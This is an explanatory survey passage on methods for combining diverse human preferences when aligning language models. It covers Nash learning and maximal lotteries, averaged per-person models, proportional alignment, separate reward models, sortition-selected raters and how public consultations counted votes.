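Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an alternative to RLHF that uses pairwise votes directly instead of a single score. Two versions of a model compete by replying to the same prompt, and a version does well if raters tend to prefer its reply. Training aims for an equilibrium, a way of replying that no other would beat on average.

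Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this equilibrium is a voting rule known since the 1960s. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery that gives each option a the probability p(a) is maximal if

Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q, where the sum runs over all pairs of options. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, it gets all the probability. In the example, blunt criticism beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so the assistant is always blunt. Adding or removing the replies without criticism makes no difference.

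When majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes the options. In the earlier example in which three equal groups of users disagree about questions on medication doses, it gives refusal, warnings and a plain answer a probability of one third each. The probabilities can be surprising when the majorities differ in size. Suppose refusal beats warnings with 70 per cent of the vote, warnings beat a plain answer with 65 per cent, and a plain answer beats refusal with 52 per cent. The maximal lottery then gives a plain answer 54 per cent of the time, refuses 41 per cent of the time and gives warnings 5 per cent of the time. These are the probabilities that leave no opponent with an advantage, not shares of support.

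Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with simulated people choosing a favourite colour. In one test, 60 per cent ranked blue first, red second and green last, and 40 per cent ranked red first, green second and blue last, the same pattern as in the example about criticism. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered "red", while the one trained with the alternative almost always answered "blue". When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue as well. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

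This confirms that the theory describes real training, but only for one prompt with three one-word answers and 2,048 simulated comparisons. There are far more real replies, and they rarely come in identical pairs of alternatives.

Nash learning does not reflect the preferences of a permanent minority in the model's output. If 51 per cent of raters always prefer one style and 49 per cent always prefer another, the model uses the first style every time.

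### Averaging models of people

A developer can also model each person separately and then average the models. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for self-driving cars, using answers from the Moral Machine website. Each person's model is a list of numbers recording how much weight they give to features such as the age of the people at risk. The car averages these lists and picks the outcome whose features have the highest weighted sum.

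Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority would get its way. They assume two groups, each with a single vector that all its members share, and outcomes whose features are spread evenly in every direction. If the angle between the two vectors is φ degrees, the groups disagree about φ/180 of all cases. When the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average lies at an angle ψ from the majority's vector, where

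tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The minority prevails in ψ/φ of the disputed cases. The table applies this to minorities of two sizes.

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a minority of 40% | Disputes won by a minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 94% | 11% | 2% |

Averaging is close to proportional when the groups mostly agree, but close to majority rule when they mostly disagree. The minority therefore loses influence in the cases where it has the most reason to want influence.

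These figures assume that everyone reports their preferences truthfully. If the groups report strategically, the majority can do better. Its vector has more weight in the average, so it can exaggerate in the direction away from the minority and bring the average back to exactly what it wants, which the minority cannot do. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into stable reports, although in some cases no stable pair of reports exists.

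These results come from a mathematical model, not from the Moral Machine data. Members of real groups differ from one another, and people who only answer questions about particular crashes would find it harder to coordinate a false report than groups that state their vectors directly.

### Matching a population's first choices

In the example about criticism, a proportional rule would make the assistant blunt in 60 per cent of its replies and gentle in 40 per cent. Drawing a ballot at random would achieve this, but it requires knowing each person's first choice, and pairwise comparisons do not always show how many people put each option first.

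For example, suppose half the raters rank blunt criticism above gentle criticism above no criticism, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise vote is a tie. Now suppose that in a second population, half the raters rank gentle above blunt above no criticism, and the other half reverse that order. Every pairwise vote is again a tie. The pairwise results are the same for both populations, even though blunt criticism is the first choice of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

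Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, get round this by calculating the largest first-choice share each option could have, given the data. Everyone who ranks an option first also prefers it to every other option, so its first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest share in any pairwise vote. They call this lowest share u, and their method gives each option a probability proportional to it. In the example about criticism, u is 0.6 for blunt, 0.4 for gentle and 0 for none, so the method recovers the 60–40 mixture. The table compares it with the other methods. In the row for RLHF with a penalty, the three options were equally likely before training.

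| Method | Blunt | Gentle | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RLHF with a penalty of τ = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms. The first two are standard. Raising an option in people's rankings never makes it less likely to be chosen, and an option that everyone prefers to another is at least as likely to be chosen. The other two are new. Population-proportional alignment requires each option's probability of being chosen to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by lying. Under their method, a group with a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose, since it would let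 a group of 40 per cent reach 70 per cent, but a tighter one applies in many cases. In the example, neither camp can gain by misreporting.

The fraction in the first new axiom can be well below 1. With the tied votes, the method gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so an option that half the people rank first gets two thirds of its proportional share of one half. No method that uses only comparisons could guarantee a higher fraction in every case with three options. With M options the limit is 2/M, so the guarantee is weak when there are many options.

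Proportional alignment also conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by a majority. In the example, if the assistant always chooses blunt criticism, the 40 never get the response they prefer. Kim and colleagues therefore make each option's probability proportional to u × exp(βu), where β is adjustable. When β is 0, the result is the proportional mixture. At β = 10, the assistant would be blunt 92 per cent of the time, and at very high values it would always choose the Condorcet winner.

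Researchers measured the trade-off between win rate and proportionality using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people prefer the recommended film to one picked at random, and the proportionality score is the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-served group receives. RLHF and Nash learning had win rates of 0.78 and 0.77, and both had proportionality scores of zero. The proportional method had a win rate of 0.60 and a proportionality score of 0.49. Groups that lied about their preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β = 1.

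The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people, and their method scored only 0.09 for proportionality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, scored zero. On ordinary prompts, the new method scored 0.50 and DPO 0.38 when groups wanted different styles of reply, but 0.14 and 0.13 when they wanted different levels of expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the trained models' replies into groups, so the experiment involved no human raters. The guarantee of proportionality also covers only first choices, so it does not protect a compromise that everyone ranks second.

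### Separate rewards for separate groups

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) try to stop one group's preferences from interfering with another's by sorting comparisons into clusters and fitting a separate reward model to each. Their data came from 60 simulated raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred short replies, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones.

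A single reward model predicted 46.9 per cent of the choices correctly, and the separate models predicted 67.9 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose least for the group that the single model had predicted best, from 56.2 to 63.5 per cent, and that group became the worst predicted.

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF lets majorities dominate, but their experiment cannot show this. They label one group the majority and the others minorities, although all three had 20 members, so size cannot explain why the single model served one group better. The model's accuracy was also below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which makes it a poor baseline.

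The researchers did not train a language model with the separate rewards, so they did not have to decide which one to use. Separate rewards are a form of personalisation if each user can choose a reward, but if everyone has to share one assistant, the developer still needs a majority or proportional rule to decide between the groups.

### Choosing raters by lot

Changing the aggregation rule is of limited use if the raters do not resemble the people the assistant will serve. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose their members by lottery, with quotas for characteristics such as age and education. They started with PRISM, a public dataset that records each rater's background, and set quotas on seven characteristics to match the US adult population. Among the lotteries that meet the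 quotas, the method uses one that gives the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they trained a model only on the choices of 145 selected raters. For the "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection. They compared the results with a model trained on all the raters without these weights, and with one trained on 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

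The evaluation used the 75 principles from the public consultation in Huang and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The largest hard-panel model beat the one trained on all raters 61.8 per cent of the time and the one trained on PRISM's representative group 57.6 per cent of the time. The soft-panel model beat the one trained on all raters only 52.0 per cent of the time.

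The difference between the two panels is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel has the same training objective as the average hard panel. Better representation therefore cannot fully explain the hard panel's success. They drew only one hard panel for training, and it may have been an unusually good one. Its dataset was also small, so training used each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full set. This repetition changed the model more, but adjusting for that reduced the differences only slightly.

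Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study, and no person judged the answers. The method also changes who votes but not how training combines the votes. Sana and colleagues trained their models using DPO with a penalty of τ = 0.1, which by the formula given earlier turns a 60–40 split in opinion into about 98–2, however representative the panel is.

### Following each rater across prompts

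Peters proposes bringing proportional rules into RLHF by treating each prompt as a round of voting. Conitzer and colleagues had suggested combining several people's rankings of the replies to each prompt before fitting the reward model. But if the developer combines the rankings separately for each prompt, the same majority can win every time. Peters would track how each rater fared on earlier prompts and give priority to those who had often lost. In the example where 60 per cent dislike emojis, the combined rankings would favour emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts.

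A developer would need to know which rater made each choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists the typical contents of preference datasets as prompts, replies, the raters' choices and often the times of those choices. Each rater can also judge only a few prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two raters agree in general.

Nobody has tested the proposal, and Peters warns that proportionality might disappear when the developer fits the reward model. A calculation suggests that it often would. Suppose the proportional rule favours emojis on 40 of 100 prompts and rejects them on the other 60, and nothing about the prompts explains the difference. The Bradley–Terry fit then scores replies without emojis higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The raters' original votes would have produced the same gap, and a model that maximises the score would never use an emoji.

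The minority's share could survive if its prompts had something in common. For instance, the assistant could use emojis in casual conversation but not in work documents. Alternatively, the developer could replace the last stage of training with one that reproduces a mixture, as Kim and colleagues do.

Another difficulty is that raters' choices mix judgments of quality with taste. Peters asks what proportionality should mean when some of a rater's votes are about which reply is correct. A rater who had lost several votes by misjudging facts would gain priority in the next vote on tone, and losing votes on tone would give a rater extra influence over facts.

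### How developers have counted public votes

Developers who consult the public about model behaviour must also choose a counting rule. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying its rates of agreement in two opinion groups. If all 60 members of one group support a statement and all 40 members of the other oppose it, the score is 1 × 0 = 0. The score would be the same with groups of 90 and 10, so the rule gives each group something close to a veto, whatever its size. But it protects only the groups into which participants are sorted, not a minority spread across both. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and will probably pass.

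The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's own principles, and it did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Because the experiment did not compare ways of counting the votes, it cannot show what a majority or proportional rule would have produced.

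OpenAI's 2025 consultation, which had no single formula for combining judgments, compared participants' rankings of replies with the Model Spec by having an AI model apply the document to rank the same replies. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

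In one procedure, an AI model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This favours majorities: if 60 people prefer one reply and 40 another, switching to the majority's choice raises agreement from 40 to 60 per cent. In another procedure, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety and practical concerns, so the votes were only advisory. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether they supported the final proposals.

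*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same consultation, describes how participants wrote criteria for a good reply and rated criteria from −10 to 10. In a follow-up study, the researchers used an explicit rule to combine people's rankings of replies: they averaged each reply's position. This is equivalent to the Borda count, in which a reply loses one point for each place it drops. In the example about criticism, the average positions are 1.6 for gentle, 1.8 for blunt and 2.6 for none, so gentle criticism wins again.

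Hitzig and colleagues averaged the ratings for each criterion. Averaging reflects how strongly people feel, but it also rewards exaggeration. If 60 people rated the use of emojis at −2 and 40 rated it at 10, the average would be 2.8, and the criterion would count in favour of emojis. The full version of the dataset gives slightly more weight to criteria with more ratings, so a criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as a criterion with one.

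A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each prompt and leaves out any that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views of their participants. For example, when the prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants proposed both that the model should set out the arguments on each side and that it should take a clear position. The shorter version kept only the first proposal.

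The follow-up study covered 140 prompts and 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. When two replies scored differently under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs, so they predicted the crowd's overall order more accurately than they predicted individual choices. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score and rewrite replies and did not report training a model on them. They published all the criteria, including those that conflict, so other researchers can try different ways of combining the ratings.
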